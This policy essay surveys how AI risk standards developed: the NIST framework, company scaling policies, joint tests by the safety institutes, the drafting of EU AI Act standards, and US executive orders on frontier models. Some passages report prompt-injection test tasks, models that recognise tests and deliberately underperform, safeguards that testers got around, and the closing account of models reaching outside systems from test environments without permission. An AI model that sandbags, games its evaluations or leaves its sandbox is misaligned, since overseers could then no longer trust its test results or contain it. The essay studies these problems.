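The US Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after about 18 months of work that included public workshops and comments from more than 240 organisations. Its advice falls under four headings: assigning responsibilities within the organisation ("govern"), identifying a system's uses and the people it could harm ("map"), testing the system ("measure"), and deciding what to do next ("manage").

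NIST's framework is voluntary. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, but it advises developers to stop work on a system whose risks are unacceptable until they can manage them. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to NIST's framework. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an AI law that offered a legal defence to companies that followed either document and corrected their own violations. The legislators left the text of both documents unchanged and gave the experts an authority they had not asked for.

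### Company frameworks and the summits

Neither document specified what a developer should do if a model turned out to be dangerous. AI companies wrote the first detailed answers. In September 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published one the same month. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

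These documents consist mainly of if-then rules. A company names a dangerous ability, describes the tests that would reveal it, and lists the safeguards it must have in place before it goes further. For example, it might say that if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the company will not release it until it has secured the model's weights against theft and shown that ordinary users cannot direct it to attack anyone. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards.) The company writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result, and can change the rule. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

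Governments became involved through international summits. In November 2023, at a summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious harm. The declaration contained no test or threshold. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the big American developers and Zhipu AI of China. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments had no penalties, and each company chose its own thresholds.

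In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris, but governments agreed on none there. The companies did rather better on their own promise, and 12 of them published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

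### The institutes and their joint tests

The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others soon had their own. The institutes gave governments their own staff who could test models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. NIST, which housed the American institute, reported that the testers had access for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the testing voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to stop a release.

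In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In a pilot exercise that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to learn whether three competent teams would get the same results, so they chose old tests that good models had nearly mastered.

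| Institute | School maths (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | Instructions given for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The three teams' maths scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had given the model eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) recounts. They found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and allowed replies of different lengths. Once they fixed this, the results nearly matched.

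The model scored higher on reading in the American team's tests because that team had spent more time improving its instructions, not because of a bug. If a rule had set the danger line at 80, the model would have crossed it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. A testing standard therefore has to specify how hard testers should try, and the right amount of effort depends on whether they want to know what a model usually does or the most it can do.

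A second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages and more than 6,000 translated prompts. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was harmful, even within one language and with a detailed guide, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore ran both models on its own platform, wrote the guide and led the analysis. Kenya checked the Kiswahili results but did not choose the models or the measures, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. When only a few members have the engineers and computers to run a test, a network of government institutes can be as unequal as a committee of companies.

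The third exercise tested two agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or hid an instruction to leak private data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted refusing a harmless request as a failure, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. The better agent passed about 57 percent of tasks in its best language.

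Because people grade slowly, the institutes also tried two AI models as judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with human graders on about 23 percent of cases and the other on about 28 percent, and that the judges were more lenient in most languages. (UK AISI is the British institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.) If all of the first judge's disagreements were lenient, an agent that people passed 57 percent of the time would appear to pass 80 percent of the time.

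The hacking part of the exercise found a fault that makes a model look safer than it is. The two models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, which a tester would miss without reading the transcripts. If a fifth of the 299 attempts in the network break-in test had hit a bug that made success impossible, the other 239 would rule out only success rates of about 1.25 percent or more, instead of 1 percent or more.

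The exercises used few models, and the participants called their safety findings indicative. Their findings about method are stronger, because three teams that got different answers could trace most of the difference to particular choices.

### What the network does now

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety". The ten members, which do not include China, are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

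In February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe each test separately, state their uncertainty, check transcripts for errors, and report enough detail for others to repeat the work. The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described its aims differently from the British, though both governments endorsed the same technical advice. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

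The network finished its first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for independent testers who use existing tests and grade the answers by computer. It advises them to check whether a test has become too easy to tell good models apart, whether a model may have seen the questions in training, and whether an AI judge agrees with people on a sample of answers.

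The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, tests of safeguards, tests of agents, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something harmful. A regulator would most need these parts to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

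### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared account of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Most were from universities and research institutes, and none listed a large AI developer as an employer.

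The writers send early drafts to outside specialists, then combine the chapters and send them to three groups of reviewers: a panel of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and a group of companies and civil society organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. The panel "provided technical feedback only", so a government can object to a sentence but cannot vote on it or trade it for another. China has a nominee on the panel. The published list does not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

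Governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line, which lets them soften the scientists' wording but makes it hard for them to disown the result afterwards. They have less power over the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report avoids this softening, but no government has committed itself to its contents. Governments still have some influence over its subject matter and funding, since they set the original mandate and Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. After a consultation, the 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

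The report matters to standards because it is the closest thing to an agreed description of what researchers know, though it is not itself a standard and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues write that testing models reliably before release has become harder, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests.

### Was there a consensus to displace?

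AI experts had largely agreed on how to conduct tests. People who complain that diplomats are displacing these experts usually assume that some agreement existed. The eight areas of consensus would not surprise any experimental scientist, and the pilot exercise had shown why each institute should publish its settings.

Experts also mostly agreed on security. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or their own staff. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of protection, from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on this work. Security specialists could agree quickly because they had decades of experience with theft from other companies. They disagreed more about which level a given model needed.

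That question depends on how dangerous the model is, and there was much less agreement about that. Several companies adopted a threshold for models that help people with little training make a biological weapon. But they described the help as "significant" or "meaningful", and a tester cannot tell from those words whether a 20 percent rise in a novice's chance of success crosses the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. This was prudent, but it let the companies avoid deciding whether the models were over the threshold, so nobody had to say what the threshold was.

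Experts also disagreed about how to show that a model lacks an ability. Statistics can bound a model's chance of success under fixed conditions, but not how well it would do with better instructions, and scores on the reading test changed by nearly ten points when only the instructions changed. The calculation would also be invalid if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. Some researchers therefore prefer to assume that a capable model has the dangerous ability and to rely on safeguards.

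To show that a safeguard works, testers have to show that nobody can get past it. By late 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some took its experts many hours. Whether that delay is enough protection depends on how patient attackers are and how much harm a single success would do.

A few critics rejected the approach itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two American computer scientists, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. They thought governments should put more effort into defending likely targets, for example with email filters against fraud, and less into testing models. Both contributed to Bengio's report, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They could all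 contribute to the same report because it described the evidence and made no recommendations.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reached a similar judgement by examining ordinary risk management. It surveyed established standards, found that developers had applied them to frontier AI only to a limited extent, and listed unresolved problems at every stage of risk management. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that formal standards bodies should not try to standardise the frontier at all. They proposed that ISO and IEC write standards for well-established problems and partner with newer, faster organisations that write detailed specifications for the newest problems.

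If governments now set the thresholds, they will mostly be taking that decision from company boards, because experts had not settled it. Governments would override an expert consensus if they bargained over how tests are conducted, for example by agreeing that testers need not report how many attempts they made.

The experts were also rarely independent of the companies. Eighteen firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The British institute hired some of its senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could examine an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Company researchers had an incentive to play down a danger that would delay a launch. Some critics instead suspected the leading firms of exaggerating dangers to win rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

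NIST had faced the same problem with the NSA's advice on ciphers, and in the AES competition it had rival teams attack one another's designs in public. AI companies have rarely tested one another's models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025, but on models they had already released.

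## The European AI Act and the standards it depends on

The European Union passed a law on acceptable AI risk while experts who test AI models still disagreed about how much risk that was, and it left much of the answer to experts. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety part in a machine. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable" and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for either. Companies are supposed to find the details in harmonised standards, most of which do not yet exist in late 2026.

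### From the Act to the Official Journal

Since 1985 EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act follows the same route, which the European Commission described in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Act states a requirement, for example that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system.
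2. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which lists the subjects and a deadline. The bodies have to accept it before work starts.
3. A technical committee writes a draft.
4. The national standards bodies open the draft to public comment and vote on it, in a stage called the Enquiry. Normally they vote again on the corrected text, in the Formal Vote.
5. The Commission checks the result against the Act and, if it is satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
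6. A company whose system meets the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it.

Even after the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies that had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The request covered ten topics: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedures for checking compliance.

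Article 41 of the Act, in its 2024 version, lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that neglects fundamental rights. A committee of member states votes on them. Following common specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. They are somewhat more binding, however, because a company that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

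### Why the drafts were late

JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. According to Hennessy and Mügge, it had 40 projects in November 2025, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extended deadline of August.

Adopting existing international standards could have saved time, but the Commission ruled that the most obvious candidate, SC 42's management standard ISO/IEC 42001, did not suit the Act's requirement for a quality management system because the two meant different things by "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that it dealt with operational risk, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 had already declined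 in 2024 to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates. The committee therefore had to write much of its own material.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They criticised the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. They used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC had agreed with the Commission, and two of its criteria are hard to satisfy together. A harmonised standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but must also avoid interpreting the law.

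Suppose hiring software shortlists 20 percent of the men who apply and 17 percent of equally qualified women. Statisticians can write a reproducible test to measure the gap, but somebody has to decide whether three points is legal. If a standards committee names a figure, it has interpreted anti-discrimination law, and if it doesn't, each company will choose its own. Legislators could have settled this in the Act by stating how much bias they would tolerate, or at least who should decide.

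The Commission does not give this as a cause of the delay, but the committee's progress is consistent with it. On 14 October 2025 the working group on quality management unanimously agreed its draft, which deals mostly with a company's procedures. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the same working group had only just finished handling requests to reconsider the definitions and basic requirements in its risk management draft, and still had to settle the risk management process itself.

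### The October 2025 fast-track

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work froze new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards adopted two exceptional measures, which they hoped would make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if the national bodies approved a draft at the Enquiry, CEN-CENELEC would publish it without the Formal Vote.

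Small groups of editors prepare drafts in most standards bodies, and a committee of 1,000 experts can hardly write a text together. Critics still worry about the drafting group because most of the experts lost their place in the detailed writing and had only one more chance to comment before the Enquiry. The change to the vote is more serious. Under the ordinary procedure, members comment at the Enquiry, the committee revises the draft, and members can reject the revised text. Under the fast-track, CEN-CENELEC will publish the standard first and deal with the comments in the next version.

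A statistician might point out during the Enquiry that a test for bias uses far too few cases to detect a gap of three points. If enough national bodies had voted yes, CEN-CENELEC could still publish the test unchanged. The Commission might refuse to cite it, but if it did not notice the problem, companies could rely on the faulty test until a new version replaced it. The IETF, which works by rough consensus, would not publish the test while the objection was unanswered.

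According to ETUC, some JTC 21 experts raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. Hennessy and Mügge cite press reports that national bodies in Europe and the United States also objected to what one headline called a pause in the consensus process. American engineers have no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but they work with many of the same people in SC 42, where the two sides develop some standards in parallel. The press reports described eroding trust in that arrangement.

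CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the Enquiry remained open to everyone, and that it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. Its best argument was about timing. The main high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026, and a standard that everybody agreed on would have been little use to companies if it arrived after they had to comply.

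The boards that took the decision belong to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, not governments. Hennessy and Mügge argue that it would be exceptional interference if the European Commission had pressed for the measures. The Commission has since written that it "urged" CEN and CENELEC to act on the delay. It did not say it had asked for these particular measures, and it probably did not need to ask for them, because the missed deadlines had already given it legal grounds to replace the standards with common specifications.

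The Commission wrote in the same reply that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its stated reason was respect for consensus among industry and society. The Commission may also have lacked the staff, since just commenting on the drafts in February 2025 had taken a dozen officials from several departments.

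### The law waits for the standards

EU governments and the Parliament postponed the law on 29 May 2026 by passing an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation lists the missing standards as one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

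Lawmakers and experts therefore depend on each other. The Commission can veto a standard, but JTC 21's delay helped move a deadline that only legislators could change. Companies that dislike the rules, some of which take part in the committee, may thus have a reason to draft slowly. Nobody has produced evidence that any company did this, and the difficulty of the subject explains much of the delay. But postponing the law whenever standards are late would reward further delays.

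On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The working group had agreed unanimously on this quality management standard a year earlier, before the drafting group could have begun. The standard helps a provider show that it has the organisation and procedures the Act requires, but it creates no presumption that the provider's system is accurate, fair or secure.

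The others were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The table shows what stage the main ones had reached when the fast-track began.

| Subject | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the Commission for a preview before the Enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | One combined draft, with its scope newly approved |
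| Accuracy and robustness | Scope newly approved |
| Bias | Working draft expected in December |
| Quality of datasets | Working draft expected in December |

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate drafts in 2026, so the committee has since divided that work. It also lists a published CEN-CENELEC standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the Commission's ten topics. The first high-risk duties apply to providers from December 2027, but providers need the standards well before then, because a company can't redesign its data collection in the last month. Most of the key standards now seem unlikely to be ready by the end of 2026, as planned.

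### Corporate weight and national votes

The Commission was already worried about large technology companies' influence over European standards before it wrote its AI request. In 2022 it complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI, where a firm's votes depend on its size, than bodies representing whole communities of stakeholders. That December the EU amended its standardisation law so that only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. ETSI changed its rules to comply, and the Commission gave it only a secondary role in the AI request.

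The 2022 rule moved votes from companies to national standards bodies, many of them private, rather than to ministries. These bodies choose their experts from volunteers, who are often employees of firms that can spare them for months of meetings. A company can no longer outvote a small country in ETSI on a requested standard, but it can still send experts to several national committees to try to persuade the other members.

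Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI work. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics on who the experts work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

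The best available figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is evidence against outright corporate domination, but it is weaker than it first appears. The results are available only on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered. The "independents" may also include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the campaigners asked for client lists. Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, since one well-paid expert who writes every draft can matter more than ten who attend when they can.

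Other interests do have some power in the committee. An association of small businesses leads the working group drafting the risk management standard, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU funds part of this, giving the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade unions €366,000, for standards work on every subject, not only AI. In ISO and IEC, such groups have no right to take part, and some committees have turned them away.

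The Commission also defended the companies' presence, arguing that they know the technology and will have to use the standards, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every company that sells AI systems. These are good reasons to let companies take part, but they do little to justify hiding who they are. The IETF also depends heavily on corporate engineers, yet it publishes its discussions, so anyone can check who proposed a clause and how others responded.

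In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for a meeting to discuss unresolved issues. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the release of approved harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. But the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission argued that drafts are not yet law and that releasing the papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

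Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Her office published these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). They do not bind the Commission, which can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more open, so the committee's minutes may well stay private.

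### How officials steer the committee

The campaigners thought that the Commission supervised the standards bodies too little. Hennessy and Mügge, two political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, worry about the opposite. They compared the Commission's dealings with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO/IEC, using more than fifty documents and ten interviews from October 2024 to March 2025. They identified eleven tactics of control, which they grouped under six kinds of inducement:

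| Kind of inducement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Formal authority | Legal recognition of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which the EU could withdraw; the 2022 rule on votes |
| Persuasion | Promoting "trustworthy AI" from 2019, a concept that ISO and JTC 21 later took up |
| Negotiation | Bargaining over the scope of a request before issuing it; sending officials to meetings |
| Material support | Part of the bodies' income; ETSI's share fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, without public explanation |
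| Ideational support | Convening a high-level forum; citing a standard in the Official Journal, or declining to |
| Negative inducements | Criticising ETSI in public and moving it to second place in the AI request |

Much of this is ordinary for a government that has delegated work, but the Commission's involvement in the drafting is more unusual. Formally, the Commission may not interfere in the content once the standards bodies have accepted a request. But the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory in writing that it was involved in the AI work "much more than usual". It later told the Ombudsman that seven officials are registered with JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission is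 also assessing the finished standards itself, when it would ordinarily use outside consultants.

The statement about unusual involvement is credible because it comes from the Commission itself. It is much less certain what officials do in the meetings. Two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act, but the researchers had so few sources that they marked this tactic as "not observed". All ten interviews were off the record and unrecorded, so nobody else can check them. The interviewees were the people the researchers could reach, not a representative sample. One policymaker insisted that people in working groups win only with knowledge and arguments, never through political pressure. A policymaker might be expected to say so, but many engineers report the same about other committees.

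The interviews ended seven months before the fast-track. Hennessy and Mügge treat the fast-track as the most striking case of interference and as a sign that the EU is moving towards a public takeover of European standardisation. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they could not establish that the Commission had asked for the measures. Their warning that such interventions could damage the reputation of European standards abroad is more convincing, since an American or Japanese company has less reason to accept a text that it thinks officials forced through.

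Court rulings also drew the Commission further into the committee's work. In 2016, in a dispute over defective building stone in Ireland, the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. The Commission later tightened its checks. Once a standard has legal effects, officials may have to defend it in court, so they want to read it early.

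### The Code of Practice

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It sets extra duties for the most capable ones, which could help somebody break into a well-defended network. No European standard covers these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament. The Commission points companies to a Code of Practice instead.

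The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, including Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others could comment on successive drafts between November 2024 and July 2025. The experts also held separate workshops with the companies that build the models, and campaigners complained that this gave those companies too much influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the finished code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

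Under that chapter, a company should define levels of serious risk in measurable terms before it releases a model, test the model against them, and give the AI Office its reasons. The company still chooses the levels, as it did under its own earlier framework, but it now has to justify them to a regulator that can investigate and fine it.

Only harmonised standards and common specifications can give a presumption of conformity, so a company does not gain one by signing the code. The code also leaves room for later interpretation. One commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities for serious risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to read that commitment, with a detailed checklist for companies. Independent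 experts wrote the code, but the Commission department that supervises the companies published this interpretation, so they have good reason to follow it.

The Commission had more control over who took part here than in JTC 21, because it picked the chairs itself instead of leaving the choice to national bodies. It also got a finished text in about nine months. In both processes, the Commission still delegated the writing to experts, who could change the text for technical reasons. The Commission mainly chose the subjects and judged whether the result served the law, which is a proper job for a public authority. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of whose harm the standard counted as a risk, an issue that expertise in statistics would not have settled.

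The fast-track came closest to displacement, because it allowed CEN-CENELEC to publish a text before answering the objections to it. But engineers and other specialists still wrote the text, and no government traded a clause for something else. Common specifications would be full displacement, since officials and a vote of member states would decide the content. The Commission has kept that power in reserve. It is most likely to use it for the subjects where JTC 21 is furthest behind, such as bias, and on those subjects the decision still to be made was political from the start.

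## The United States moves AI testing from a standards agency to the White House

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the government has always tested AI models under executive orders and by agreement with the companies. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, days before the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. Even when a standards agency ran the testing, the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

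President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. It still published some of its work, including a comparison that autumn of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This result suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, but anybody could download the DeepSeek models and check it.

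In April 2026 the department hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. By August members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

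### Executive Order 14409

That spring Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to a small group of trusted organisations. Trump shelved a planned order on frontier models and then signed it after all on 2 June, as Fortune (2026) reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to defend federal computers and critical infrastructure. Its third section also created a new way to test AI models, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out:

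1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is over the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
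4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence.

NIST is only an adviser in this section of the order. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the process. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is over the threshold, after consulting several officials named in the order, none from NIST. This reverses the arrangement for ciphers, where NIST decided and the NSA advised.

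The NSA knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, so it is a reasonable agency to write a hacking test. But it also has an interest in the result, as it did with DES. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. The NSA breaks into foreign computers and gains from seeing strong hacking models early, so it has a reason to set the threshold low. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the threshold is classified.

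The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the scheme as "voluntary in form" but stressed how much machinery it creates. Companies also had reason to doubt that they could safely refuse. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and a developer that remembered this might well accept an optional 30-day review. However, the order gives the government no way to make a developer take part.

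The process covers only hacking, and not biological and chemical weapons, which the centre at NIST had also been assigned. A model could therefore pass the NSA's benchmark easily and still give a novice substantial help with a pathogen.

### An unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the terms on which companies would take part, and they roughly met that deadline. White House officials went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post whose details are less certain than the order's text. In Goryachev's summary the 30 days run up to a model's public release, whereas in the order they run up to its release to trusted partners. Under Goryachev's version, the government and the power companies might get the model on the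 same day, and the government would have no time to test it alone.

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework it had finalised in August, so nobody outside the process could settle the point by reading it.

The government has an obvious reason to classify the benchmark, because a realistic hacking test may include software flaws that nobody has repaired yet. That reason does not apply to the framework, which governs matters such as confidentiality, timing and the choice of partners. Developers who were not at the August meeting needed to know those terms to decide whether to volunteer. The secrecy also fits poorly with advice the American government endorsed in February 2026, as a member of the international network of institutes, that testers should report enough detail for others to repeat their work.

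### The Accord of 29 September

Over the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some technology executives suggested slowing frontier development. On 29 September Trump invited them to the White House, where he and the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

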